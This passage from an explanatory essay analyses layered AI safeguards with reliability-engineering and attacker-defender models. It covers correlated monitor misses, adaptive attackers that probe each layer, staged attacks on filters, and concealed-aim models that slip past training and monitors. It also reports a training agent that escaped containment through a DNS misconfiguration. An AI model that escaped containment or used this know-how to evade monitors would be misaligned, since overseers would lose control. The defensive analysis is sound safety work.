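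n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − m).

It takes 299 tests without a miss to support a miss rate below 1%, and 2,995 to support one below 0.1%. The number of tests needed is roughly three divided by the miss rate.

It makes sense to plan for more than 299 tests, because a single miss raises the number required for the 1% claim to 473. Even a safeguard with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 tests without a miss.

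Testing many safeguards can make the best one look more effective than it is. If ten safeguards each miss 1% of cases, and each is tested on a separate set of 300 cases, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will catch all 300 of its cases. A developer who picks the winner should test it again on new cases before trusting the result.

The arithmetic also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) say in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that this requires each kind of case to come up as often in testing as in operation, and the tester to judge correctly whether the system failed. Under those conditions, they think testing can support claims of failure rates as low as about one in 10,000.

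AI developers seldom meet those conditions. Anthropic's auto mode classifier, for example, missed a larger share of real dangerous actions than of artificial data thefts. Testing more cases of both kinds would give more precise estimates of both miss rates, but it wouldn't show which mix of cases the classifier will face. Coit and Zio similarly argue that when sources of reliability data conflict, collecting more data may only increase the conflict.

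Test cases also need to be independent of each other. Estimating safety bounds from agent records that lack this independence is an open problem, according to Bensalem and colleagues. Actions from one session share a task, so a monitor that misses one of them is more likely to miss the next. Suppose a developer has 3,000 harmful actions from 30 sessions of 100 actions each, and misses within a session have a correlation of 0.1. The usual correction for clustered samples divides 3,000 by 1 + 99 × 0.1, which gives the equivalent of about 275 independent cases, too few to support even the 1% claim.

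Test results can fail to carry over at all when the cases change. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, trained six open language models to classify network traffic. Each model returned every label that scored above a threshold, which Li set so that it would rarely exclude the correct label. On traffic from a different dataset, the same thresholds excluded the correct label 100% of the time, even for a model whose top guess was right 78% of the time. The failure was at least visible, because the models almost always returned no label.

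### Why joint misses are harder to measure

Suppose two layers have each stopped all 299 of their test cases. This supports a joint miss rate below 1%, because the joint rate can't exceed either layer's miss rate. The multiplication rule would give 0.01%, but these tests don't support that figure. To support it directly, a developer would have to run nearly 30,000 harmful cases through both layers without a joint miss.

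Seeing even one joint failure can take many tests. Li shows that if two stages fail together at a rate q, a 95% chance of seeing at least one joint failure requires ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q) cases. For the twelve systems Li studied, in which a language model first classifies an attack and then identifies the variant, the formula gave between 102 and 2,966 cases. An early round of tests used at most 397 cases per system, and two systems showed no joint failures. Seeing no joint failures in a few hundred cases therefore doesn't show that the layers are independent.

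Counting the outcome of interest directly is also better than estimating it from separate measurements. Li's systems fail if either stage fails, so the outcome of interest was a failure in at least one stage. In a larger round of tests, counting that outcome directly gave an average upper limit of 8.6%. Combining separate limits for each stage and for their overlap gave 9.9%, barely better than the 10% that Li could guarantee without measuring the overlap. For a stack of safeguards, direct counting means counting the harmful cases that get past every layer.

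Testing layers in pairs doesn't determine how often three fail together, as with the third monitor earlier. In one of Li's examples, three stages each fail half the time, and every pair fails together 27% of the time. All three could then fail together anywhere from 4% to 27% of the time.

### Ignorance of a fixed rate

Layers fail together more often than the multiplication rule predicts when some cases are harder than others. Not knowing the layers' miss rates can have the same effect on the expected result. Suppose two monitors have the same miss rate, and a developer thinks it is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18. Perhaps both monitors did well on the same tests, and the developer suspects that the tests were too easy. The average miss rate is 0.10, and multiplying the two averages gives 0.010. But either both monitors are good or both are bad, so even if their misses are otherwise independent,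 the expected joint miss rate is

½ × 0.02² + ½ × 0.18² = 0.0164.

The increase occurs because the developer's doubts about the two monitors are linked. If they were unrelated, multiplying the averages would give the right answer. Before multiplying two estimates, it therefore helps to check whether one mistake could have made both too low.

In the earlier example, two monitors both miss 18% of long cases and 2% of short ones, so about 164 of 10,000 harmful attempts will get past both. The expected number is the same if both monitors instead have one fixed miss rate for all cases, and the developer thinks it is equally likely to be 18% or 2%. But the actual number will then be about 324 or about 4.

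Engineers call variation between cases aleatory uncertainty and ignorance of a fixed rate epistemic uncertainty. Littlewood and Rushby describe these as uncertainty "in the world" and "about the world", respectively. Testing can remove epistemic uncertainty. In this example, fifty representative harmful cases would usually show which rate is correct, because a monitor would miss about one at the lower rate and about nine at the higher. Testing can also show how common hard cases are, but the variation remains because testing doesn't make those cases easier.

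### A layer that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid the problem of hard cases for one type of stack. Their work grew out of the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power plant with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to credibly claim that it contains no mistakes. Its target was therefore to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and might have no design faults.

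For the simple layer, they replace the failure rate with the probability that the layer is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Call this probability p_B, and call the complex layer's failure rate p_A. If the simple layer is perfect, the stack never fails. If it is imperfect, they assume the worst, which is that it fails every time the complex layer does. This gives

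joint failure rate ≤ p_A × p_B.

The developer can multiply the probabilities here because whether the simple layer contains a fault doesn't depend on the case it is handling. A failure by the complex layer suggests that the case is hard, but a hard case doesn't make the simple layer more likely to contain a fault. If both layers certainly had faults, the developer would also need to know how much their hard cases overlap.

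The people assessing the system don't know p_A and p_B exactly, though, and their doubts about the two may be linked. If the complex layer fails a test because its designers misunderstood what the system had to do, the simple layer may rest on the same misunderstanding. Littlewood and Rushby put all such doubts into one number, C, the probability of a shared fault that makes the whole stack fail:

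joint failure rate ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B.

They consider values of 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for p_A and 1 in 100 for p_B plausible for a well-designed system. The bound is then about 2 in 100,000, and half of it comes from C. Improving both layers to 1 in 10,000 would lower p_A × p_B to 1 in 100 million, but the bound would stay just above 1 in 100,000. British assessors commonly reject claims that any system's failure probability is below roughly 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, partly because doubts of this kind never disappear.

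An airliner's fuel emergency in 2005 shows how a shared fault can defeat an independent check. Two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London, although other tanks held plenty of fuel, because the computer controlling the fuel pumps could not send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the plane's warning system suppressed its alarms unless both fuel computers had failed. A flawed test of whether a fuel computer was healthy disabled both the pumping and the warning.

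Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) continued this work, and one of their results holds even if the doubts about A and B are related. An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident that p_B is too, can be at least 85% confident that the stack fails less than once in 100 million demands. This rule, "multiply the claims and add the doubts", works because the chance of being wrong about at least one claim can't exceed 5% plus 10%.

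#### Containment as the simple layer

The best candidate for an AI safeguard that might be perfect is very simple containment, such as a computer with no network hardware. A model-based monitor doesn't qualify, because people generally expect it to miss something.

Suppose the 5% miss rate of containment in the running example is the chance that the barrier has any gap, instead of the share of cases that get through. One monitor and containment then have a joint miss rate of at most 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005. This matches the multiplication rule's result without assuming that the monitor and the barrier fail on different cases, an assumption that decided the best purchase at 6 units.

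Few real barriers would qualify as perfect. OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents shared a service for installing software, and one such gap disproves a claim of perfection. Littlewood and Rushby hold that once a test or analysis reveals a fault, the claim fails and the whole layer needs replacing. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues instead consider a "quasi-perfect" layer, which may be a more realistic standard for a network barrier.

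C could also be much larger for AI systems than for a nuclear plant. It covers mistakes like the false belief about the network connection in Anthropic's tests, which weakened all three kinds of safeguard at once.

### Choosing by more than the average

The simplest way to choose under uncertainty is to pick the stack with the lowest expected joint miss rate. This is correct for a developer that cares only about the expected number of harms. Coit and Zio argue that most designers are more cautious and that many would accept slightly lower expected reliability to avoid a design whose reliability is very uncertain.

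One cautious approach judges each design by its bad outcomes. Coit and Smith (1998), in *Redundancy allocation to maximize a lower percentile of the system time-to-failure distribution*, choose the design with the highest lower percentile of time to failure. At the 5th percentile, for example, a designer compares the minimum time each system lasts in all but its worst 5% of outcomes. In more than 60 examples, they found that the preferred design depended on the designer's attitude to risk. They assumed that the components' behavior was known, but *Genetic algorithm to maximize a lower-bound for system time-to-failure* (2002) extends the method to components with an uncertain parameter and reaches the same conclusion from more than 90 examples.

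For each stack, a developer could find the joint miss rate that it is 95% confident the stack will not exceed, then choose the stack with the lowest such rate. Suppose one stack is known to have a joint miss rate of 0.02, while another has a 90% chance of 0.001 and a 10% chance of 0.10. The second stack has a lower average, 0.011, but its 95th percentile is 0.10, so the developer would choose the first.

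Outcomes beyond the chosen percentile don't affect the method's choice. If the chance of the bad outcome were 4% instead of 10%, the 95th percentile of the uncertain stack would fall to 0.001, and the method would pick that stack however bad the outcome might be. This is a serious weakness when the harm could be catastrophic. *Review and comparison of system reliability optimization algorithms considering reliability estimation uncertainty* (Coit, Jin and Tekiner, 2009) also covers methods that trade average reliability against its variance, or that minimize relative uncertainty while keeping reliability above a set minimum.

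#### Limiting how many estimates are wrong

Calculating percentiles requires probabilities, which a developer may not have. Robust optimization requires only a range for each estimate, and selects the option that performs best when the true values in those ranges are unfavorable. *The Robust Redundancy Allocation Problem in Series-Parallel Systems With Budgeted Uncertainty* (Feizollahi, Ahmed and Modarres, 2014) applies this method to choosing spare components.

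Assuming that every estimate takes its worst value is usually too pessimistic because, as *Trading Safety Versus Performance* (2015) explains, the estimates are unlikely to all be that wrong together. The method therefore includes a "budget of uncertainty", which limits how far the estimates can go wrong in total and has nothing to do with money. *Effective Budget of Uncertainty for Classes of Robust Optimization* (2019) describes the two extremes. A budget of zero gives the ordinary problem, which assumes every estimate is correct, and a full budget assumes every estimate takes its worst value.

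Suppose three independent layers each have an estimated miss rate of 0.10, but the true rate could be as high as 0.30. Their joint miss rate is 0.001 if all three estimates are right, 0.003 if one layer's true rate is 0.30, 0.009 if two layers' are, and 0.027 if all three are. A developer that allows for one wrong estimate would plan for a joint miss rate of 0.003.

The assumption that estimates rarely go wrong together is weak for AI safeguards. If a developer measured all three layers on the same tests and the tests were too easy, all three estimates are probably too low. Estimates that depend on the same tests should count as one when setting the limit, which in this example means planning for 0.027.

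*Distributionally Robust Design for Redundancy Allocation* describes a method that falls between these. It assumes the designer knows a few facts about each component's lifetime, such as its average and spread, and looks for the cheapest system that is reliable enough under every distribution that fits those facts. The method can also be extended to common-cause failures.

#### Minimizing regret

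Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice the developer could have made with full knowledge. In *The robust deviation redundancy allocation problem with interval component reliabilities*, Feizollahi (2012) looks for the design with the smallest maximum regret when the designer knows only upper and lower limits for each component's reliability. Planning for the worst case can favor an overly cautious stack that is mediocre in every situation. Minimizing maximum regret makes that choice less likely, because such a stack has high regret in situations where another would have been excellent.

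### The running example with uncertain numbers

Suppose the developer has 4 units to spend and is unsure of two numbers. The correlation (φ) between monitors B and C is either 0 or 0.6, the highest value Yang found between model judges in the main test. The rule layer, D, misses either 6% or 53% of cases, about what Yang's rule layer missed on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. All four combinations are equally likely. Everything else is as before, including containment (E), which misses 5%.

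| Purchase | Possible joint miss rates | Average | Worst case | Greatest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B, C | 0.010 or 0.064 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.058 |
| B, D | 0.006 or 0.053 | 0.030 | 0.053 | 0.043 |
| E | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.044 |

Choosing the two monitors leads to the greatest regret when they are highly correlated and the rule layer is good. The developer then gets a joint miss rate of 0.064, when 0.006 was possible.

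Buying one monitor and the rule layer gives the lowest average joint miss rate and the smallest maximum regret, while containment has the best worst case. The maximum regrets of 0.043 and 0.044 are practically tied. Containment improves the worst case by only 0.003 and raises the average joint miss rate by 0.020, so the monitor and the rules look like the better purchase. They have the lowest average until the chance of the 53% miss rate exceeds about 66%, above which two monitors have the lowest average.

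Containment also does best in the worst case partly because the example treats its miss rate as certain. Nobody has measured that rate, and if it could be even 6%, containment would lose its advantage. Worst-case methods can favor a safeguard because nobody has thought about how its estimate might be wrong, so a developer should give every estimate a realistic range before using a worst-case method.

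Limiting how many estimates can be wrong would make no difference here. Each stack depends on only one uncertain number, so allowing for one wrong estimate already gives the worst case.

### Paying for information

Testing uses the same budget as the safeguards. It reduces risk when it leads the developer to buy something different. The expected improvement is called the value of information. To calculate it, a developer works out the best purchase for each possible test result, averages the outcomes, and compares that average with the best expected outcome without the test.

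Without a test, the lowest average in the example is 0.0295 harms per attempt, from buying one monitor and the rule layer. With a test, the developer learns the correlation between the monitors, φ, before choosing. If φ is 0, it buys both monitors, and the rate is 0.010. If φ is 0.6, it buys one monitor and the rule layer, and the rate averages 0.0295. The overall average with the test is 0.0198, about a third lower than without it. On a route with 1,000 attempts a year, the test would prevent about ten harms annually.

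| What the developer learns before buying | Average joint miss rate |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.0295 |
| The rule layer's miss rate | 0.0215 |
| The correlation between the monitors | 0.0198 |
| Both | 0.0180 |

Learning both numbers is worth less than the sum of learning each one, because either is often enough to prevent the worst mistakes.

A real test would be imperfect, but even a modest one could be useful. Suppose the developer runs both monitors on 100 representative harmful cases and buys both only if no more than two cases get past both monitors. The expected number of joint misses is 1 if φ is 0 and about 6 if φ is 0.6. This rule lowers the average to 0.021, achieving about 85% of the improvement that would come from knowing φ exactly. Choosing between two purchases can take far fewer tests than proving that either one is safe.

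A test can't improve a purchasing decision if the developer would buy the same safeguards whatever the result. If the rule layer's possible miss rates were 6% and 30%, pairing it with a monitor would give a joint miss rate of 0.006 or 0.030. Both are lower than the average for two monitors, so testing only the rule layer couldn't change the purchase. Before paying for a test, a developer should write down what it would buy after each possible result. If the answer is always the same, it should spend the money elsewhere, unless it needs the result for another reason, such as deciding whether to release the model.

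Whether measuring a correlation is worth more than another layer depends on what the same money could buy. Suppose the 100-case test costs 1 unit and the developer has 5. It can run the test and spend the other 4 units on safeguards, for an average joint miss rate of 0.021. Or it can skip the test and buy alignment training and one monitor. If these two fail independently, their joint miss rate is 0.010, and the extra safeguard spending is clearly better.

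But the developer may not know the correlation between training and the monitor either. If that correlation (φ) is above about 0.12, the test is the better purchase. In the earlier scenarios, where some models concealed their aims, training and one monitor had a joint miss rate of 0.028, which is worse than the 0.021 with the test. A cheaper test would be easier to justify. If the test cost half a unit and the developer had 4.5 units, running it wouldn't mean giving up any safeguards, because the developer couldn't afford both training and a monitor, which together cost 5.

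## Threats that adapt to the safeguards

Every calculation so far has assumed that the safeguards don't affect the mix of harmful cases. That is reasonable for pump failures and for an agent that wipes a database by mistake. But a hostile user can study the safeguards and send the cases most likely to get through, and a capable model with concealed aims might do the same. This is probably the most serious objection to borrowing a method from reliability engineering.

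The objection to Dung and Mai's work is that it hardly matters whether safeguards normally fail under different conditions, because an intelligent adversary can make those conditions occur together. OscarD argues that an attacker can probe every layer, target its weakest point, and, with enough skill, get through any number of weak layers with little extra effort. Consumer firewalls and antivirus programs won't keep out a government's hackers, however many the defender installs. In the comments, Chris Leong compared this defense to six children lined up in front of a tank. *Strategies for Combating Sophisticated Attacks*, a paper on industrial control systems, also concludes that defense in depth alone does not prevent attacks. Its examples include Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges.

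These are good reasons to distrust miss rates measured on ordinary cases. Whether they also justify giving up on layered safeguards depends on what an attacker must do to get past each layer.

### When the attacker chooses the cases

Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* that probability applies to deliberate attacks because, although attackers know what they are doing, the system's owner doesn't know which attack will come next, or when. These probabilities may express a degree of belief rather than a measured frequency.

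For two attack detectors, they use Littlewood and Miller's covariance formula, with attacks in place of a program's inputs. The result depends on how often each kind of attack occurs, and the attackers control that. An attacker who knows both detectors' weaknesses will use only the attack that is most likely to get past the pair. If the detectors miss a given attack x independently, with probabilities θ₁(x) and θ₂(x), then

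joint miss rate against an informed attacker = highest value of θ₁(x) × θ₂(x).

In the earlier example of long and short cases, each monitor missed 18% of one kind and 2% of the other. Two monitors with the same weakness let through 1.64% of an even mix, but an attacker who sends only the kind they both miss more often gets through 3.24% of the time. Two monitors with opposite weaknesses let through 0.36% of either kind, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing one kind over the other. Using different methods therefore cuts the joint miss rate by a factor of 4.6 on the even mix and by a factor of 9 against the informed attacker.

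Diversity can therefore matter more against an adversary than against accidents. But the critics are right that φ measured on ordinary cases is a poor guide, because an attacker needs only one rare kind of attack that defeats both monitors. Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring detectors separately on each type of attack, and choosing each layer to catch the attacks most likely to get past the others. They call this tailored diversity.

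An attacker can also spend time inventing new attacks. The miss rate therefore rises with the attacker's effort, and a test measures only one point on that curve, for testers with a certain skill and amount of time. The curve can also differ between attackers, as with the guard model that let through 3% of one automated attacker's attempts and 19% of another's.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt has the same chance m of getting through, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

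1 − (1 − m)^N.

If the safeguards' joint miss rate is 0.001, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Keeping that chance below 5% would mean allowing at most 51 attempts.

*Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) uses a formula of this kind for defending sites against air attack. If x defenses each independently miss a share m of attackers, and the number of attackers is a, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − m^x)^a. The table applies this formula to layers that each miss 10% of attempts.

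| Layers | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If the layers are independent, each additional one offsets a tenfold increase in attempts, but automated attackers can make attempts with very little effort.

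The attempts may not be independent either. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the stack has no gap this attacker could ever find, and a 10% chance that it has a gap each attempt finds 1% of the time. The average miss rate is still 0.001, but the chance of a success in 1,000 attempts is only 10%. Learning has the opposite effect: if the attacker learns enough from each failure to raise the next attempt's chance of success by 1% of its current value, the chance of at least one success reaches 63% after about 240 attempts instead of 1,000.

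When each successful attack causes one harm, the expected-harm calculation already accounts for repeated attempts. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that intruders who discover a hole may exploit it intensively until someone fixes it. At a miss rate of 0.001, 10,000 independent attempts would cause about 10 harms. If the first success reveals a gap that works every time, the attacker finds it after about 1,000 attempts on average and then succeeds about 9,000 times. Halving the miss rate would reduce that total only to about 8,000. Closing each gap after 100 successes would reduce it to roughly 900, even if the attacker kept finding new gaps at the same rate. Against this kind of attacker, spending on detecting and repairing breaches may prevent more harm than spending on another filter.

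#### What limits and bans buy

A developer can also reduce the number of attempts. Suppose it notices half of all failed attempts and bans the account each time. With a joint miss rate of m and a probability d of noticing a failure, the chance that an account succeeds before the ban is

m / (m + (1 − m)d),

which is about 0.2% here. An attacker would need about 500 accounts to succeed once. If opening an account is free, the ban buys very little. If an untraceable account costs $20, the ban adds about $10,000 to the price of an attack.

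Strict bans also affect innocent users. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a user who makes 1,000 harmless requests has a 63% chance of triggering at least one alarm. Banning users only after five alarms would remove about 0.4% of such users. But even if every failure raised an alarm, an attacker would get five attempts per account, which gives a 0.5% chance of success with each account.

Limits on repeated attempts work well only when each attempt is already unlikely to succeed. Claude Code's auto mode stops and asks a person after three blocked actions in a row. If an agent kept trying dangerous actions that the classifier misses 17% of the time, it would have a 43% chance of getting at least one of the first three through, assuming the attempts were independent.

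A misaligned model can't open new accounts, but it may run as thousands of copies. The developer's equivalent of a ban is to pause all of them. If the developer does this the first time it notices an attempt, the 0.2% figure applies to the model as a whole, provided the copies don't all try at once. If the developer treats each incident as an isolated fault and lets the other copies continue, the model can make any number of attempts.

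### When the defender spends first

Attackers can also choose between routes. *Optimal Allocation of Resources for Defense of Simple Series and Parallel Systems* (Bier and Abhichandani, 2012) describes this as a problem of game theory rather than decision theory, because the defender has to plan for the best attack against whatever defense it picks. In the usual model, the defender spends its budget, and the attacker sees the result before picking a route.

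Threats that adapt can reverse the earlier advice about busy and quiet routes. In that example, one route got 1,000 attempts a year and the other got 10. Each layer stopped nine in ten attempts, so a developer with two layers did best by putting both on the busy route.

| Placement of two layers | Harms if attackers stay put | Harms if attackers pick the best route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both on the busy route | 20 | 1,010 |
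| One on each route | 101 | 101 |

Putting one layer on each route is the better choice if attackers would move more than about 82 of the 1,000 attempts to the unprotected route.

More generally, the defender should protect the route that offers the attacker the most expected damage per attempt until it offers no more than the next one, and then protect both together. This resembles planning for the worst case under uncertainty, except that here the attacker is trying to cause the worst case.

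The rule can mean leaving a route unprotected. If a success on the quiet route did only a hundredth as much damage as one on the busy route, two layers on the busy route would make the routes equally attractive, and the quiet one would need no protection. Bier (2007), in *Choosing What to Protect*, also finds that the best plan sometimes leaves a location undefended, using a model where the defender doesn't know the attacker's preferences. In that model, defending one location makes attacks on the others more likely. Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), in a different paper with the same title, find that the defender may decline a free improvement to one location, presumably because it would push the attacker toward a more damaging target. They also find that central planning is better than letting each location arrange its own defense, which is another reason for an AI developer not to give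 each team a separate budget.

Many AI harms are accidents, though, and an overeager agent doesn't search for the least protected route. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) models a defender who must use one budget to protect against both deliberate attacks and natural disasters. A developer could likewise estimate the expected harm from accidents with the original method and the expected harm from deliberate attacks by assuming the attacker's best response, then add the two.

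#### Series and parallel systems

*Protection of simple series and parallel systems with components of different values* (Bier, Nagaraj and Abhichandani, 2005) shows that the best defense depends on how the components fit together, how cost-effective protection is, and what the attacker wants. *Optimal Resource Allocation for Security in Reliability Systems* (Azaiez and Bier, 2004) derives exact rules for a defender who wants to make attacks as expensive as possible. In its model, defensive spending raises the cost of attacking a component but not the chance that the attack fails. The attacker sees the defenses, attacks each component at most once, and continues until the system is down or cannot be brought down.

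In a series system, one successful attack is enough, so the attacker starts with the component that has the lowest cost per unit of success probability. Suppose attacks on two components cost 10 and 30, and each succeeds half the time. The attacker expects to spend 10 + ½ × 30 = 25. If the defender has 20 units, each of which adds 1 to the cost of an attack, spending them all on the component that costs less to attack raises the expected cost to 45, compared with 35 if they all go to the other. The optimal rule is to protect the most attractive component until it is only as attractive as the next, and then to keep the two equally attractive.

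In a parallel system, the attacker has to defeat every component, so a single failure ends the attack. If all components cost the same to attack, the attacker starts with the strongest to avoid wasting money on the others when the attack is hopeless. The defender should therefore strengthen that component first. Suppose attacking either of two components costs 10, and they survive 90% and 50% of the time. Spending 8 units on the stronger component raises the attacker's expected total cost from 11 to 19, while spending them on the weaker one raises it only to 11.8.

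The parallel result assumes that the attacker gives up after one failure and that the defender is trying to raise the attacker's costs, so it doesn't show that a developer should strengthen its best filter first. In the example, the attack succeeds 5% of the time no matter how the defender spends the money. For computer attacks that cost almost nothing, Azaiez and Bier suggest a different model, in which defenses lower the chance of success. The paper also extends its rules to systems that mix the two arrangements, but the extension relies on a result that later turned out to be wrong.

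Newer work allows the attacker to change course partway through. Tan (2026), in *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers*, studies attackers who work through a network of safeguards and may fail at any one of them. The attacker's best strategy is to score every safeguard within reach and try the one that scores highest. A defender can compute those scores efficiently, without listing every possible sequence of attacks, and adjust its spending in response.

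### A model that cuts detection to zero

A theorem from finance goes further and says that a defender facing a strong enough attacker should stop paying for detection. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, divide a budget B between detection, D, and prevention, P. Prevention means removing a dangerous ability in advance, for example by withdrawing an agent's password to a live system. They write the total risk as

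risk = b × e^(−D) + λ(1 + δD) × e^(−2P), with D + P = B.

The first term is reversible harm, which starts at b and falls with detection. The second is irreversible harm, which grows with the attacker's capability λ and falls with prevention. Irreversible harm also grows with detection, at a rate set by δ, because attackers move effort from routes the defender watches to routes it can't watch.

Starting from no detection at all, moving a little money into detection reduces reversible harm at a rate of b. It increases irreversible harm at a rate of λ(2 + δ)e^(−2B), where the 2 comes from the lost prevention and the δ from the attacker's change of route. Detection isn't worth buying if the second rate is at least as large as the first, which happens when

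λ ≥ b × e^(2B) / (2 + δ).

With b, B and δ all set to 1, the threshold is 2.46.

This result depends mostly on the model's assumptions. In the model, detection never stops an irreversible harm, and prevention never reduces a reversible one. Even if attackers didn't change routes (δ = 0), detection spending would still fall to zero, at a threshold of 3.69. Doubling the budget B to 2 raises the threshold from 2.46 to 18.2, so a well-funded defender should keep buying detection against much stronger attackers. Nagaraj and Lee describe all their numbers as illustrative.

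The first assumption is reasonable for a monitor that reviews actions after they happen, but not for a classifier that blocks a command before it runs, as auto mode's does. For AI safeguards, the theorem is therefore best read as an argument against relying on after-the-fact monitoring to prevent irreversible harm.

Detection spending can reduce total harm even when it shifts attackers toward unwatched routes. In another of their examples, heavy detection spending raises the share of effort that attackers put into the undetectable route from 14% to 99.8%, and the harm through that route from 0.15 to 0.40, but it nearly eliminates harm through the detectable route. If both kinds of harm count equally, the total falls from 1.08 to 0.40. The spending makes the outcome worse only if harm through the undetectable route is several times as bad as harm through the detectable one.

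### One strong layer or several weak ones

In Dung and Mai's example, ten layers that each fail one time in ten are far safer against independent accidents than one layer that fails one time in a hundred. Against an attacker, which is safer depends on whether each attempt has to get past all ten layers at once.

The table gives the average number of attempts an attacker needs. In the last column, each failed attempt is assumed to have a 5% chance of alerting the developer, who then ends the attack.

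| Defense | Average attempts needed | Chance of success before the developer ends the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One strong layer | 100 | 17% |
| Ten weak layers, which the attacker must beat in a single attempt | 10 billion | 2 in a billion |
| Ten weak layers, which the attacker can beat one at a time | 100 | 2.4% |
| Ten weak layers with the same weakness | 10 | 69% |

If an attacker can work on one layer at a time and keep the progress made on earlier ones, the attempts needed for each layer add up instead of multiplying. Ten layers that take ten attempts each then take 100 attempts in total, the same as the single strong layer. Researchers have defeated layered filters on language models with staged attacks, so a developer shouldn't rely on the second row. The developer can make such attacks harder by giving the same response whichever layer blocks a request.

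In the third row, the ten weak layers still do better than the strong one because the attacker has to get through ten separate stages without alerting anyone. OscarD similarly argues that even a layer that is unlikely to stop an attacker can cause delay, raise the alarm and use up the attacker's resources. This helps only if someone acts on the alarm.

The fourth row is the critics' case. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate how it differs from the third with the internet's 13 root servers, the computers at the top of the system that translates web addresses. Any one of them can keep the service going. Destroying all 13 buildings that house them, or guessing 13 good passwords, takes nearly 13 times the effort of destroying or guessing one. But an attacker who finds a flaw in software that all 13 share can disable them all with little more effort than disabling one. If corrupting one server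 can corrupt the others, the extra servers add to the risk, because the attacker can start with any of them.

Containment has the same problem. Nagaraj and Lee simulated a compromise spreading through a group of connected agents. Starting from one agent, it reached 80% of an undivided group but only 5% of a group divided into 16 isolated segments. An attacker with a foothold in every segment would reach 80% again. Dividing the agents therefore helps little if one stolen password gives access to every segment.

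A single strong layer can be a better choice than ten weak ones if much of the work of beating one weak layer carries over to the others. As a rough model, suppose the first weak layer takes one unit of effort to beat and each further layer takes a fraction r of a unit. Ten layers then take 1 + 9r units. If the strong layer takes five units, it is the better choice when r is below about 0.44. A developer could estimate r for its own stack by having skilled testers defeat one layer and then timing them on the next.

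A single strong layer is not always available. OscarD would prefer one simple argument that a superhuman AI is safe over many weaker arguments, partly because extra components interact and make mistakes harder to spot, but acknowledges that such an argument is hard to find and may contain an unnoticed flaw. For today's systems, the nearest equivalent is a computer with no network hardware, which is a good first purchase against a capable attacker where the work allows it. Most agents need a network to be useful, so a better plan for them is a few layers with different weaknesses and enough staff to respond when one raises an alarm.

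## How AI developers divide safety effort

Leading developers describe similar plans, with a few different layers of safeguards and people ready to respond to alarms. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* proposes two lines of defense against a misaligned model. The first is training and oversight meant to produce an aligned model, and the second is monitoring and access controls that limit the harm if the first fails. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* goes further by changing the mix of safeguards as a model moves from research to staff use to public release.

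### OpenAI's mix at each stage

The table follows a summary of OpenAI's document by a Japanese news site, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Stage | How people use the model | Safeguards OpenAI relies on most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research | Training and testing in isolated environments | Isolation, monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work, outside isolation | Alignment, classifiers, monitoring |
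| External deployment | The public uses it | Alignment, classifiers, investigations after the fact |

During research, OpenAI doesn't know how well aligned a model is, so it relies mainly on containment. Staff later need the model to have access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, which rules out most containment. In the earlier scenarios, a set of safeguards without containment cost more and still left more risk, partly because a model that conceals its aims can get past both alignment training and monitors.

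The safety review before a model leaves isolation is therefore very important. In that review, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions and replays records of real coding sessions to see how the model behaves.

*OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that OpenAI ended internet access during frontier training after a series of incidents. The research environments now have three nested barriers. A sandbox limits the model's permissions, a virtual machine separates the job from the computer it runs on, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet.

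Barriers like these can still have a weakness in common. In August, OpenAI described network controls designed so that compromising one service would not be enough to reach the internet. On September 20, an agent working on a training task that involved search reached an outside chatbot through a configuration mistake in DNS, the system that matches web addresses to computers. The August controls may not have covered that environment yet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks in two independent layers.

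The monitor detected the agent's behavior, which containment had missed, within 15 minutes. A person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job, so faster detection would have helped very little. OpenAI's system now stops a job automatically when the monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. A separate system called Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function. Because a central switch could become a shared cause of failure, OpenAI designed it to stop frontier models' output if Control Room goes down. As a result, a fault in Control Room can interrupt harmless research.

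OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring. It used to concentrate on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and did not monitor every test in which a model used tools. This selective use of an expensive safeguard failed because OpenAI misjudged which work was risky, and the cybersecurity test that led to the Hugging Face attack ran without the usual monitors. OpenAI now monitors everything its frontier models do in research and internal use.

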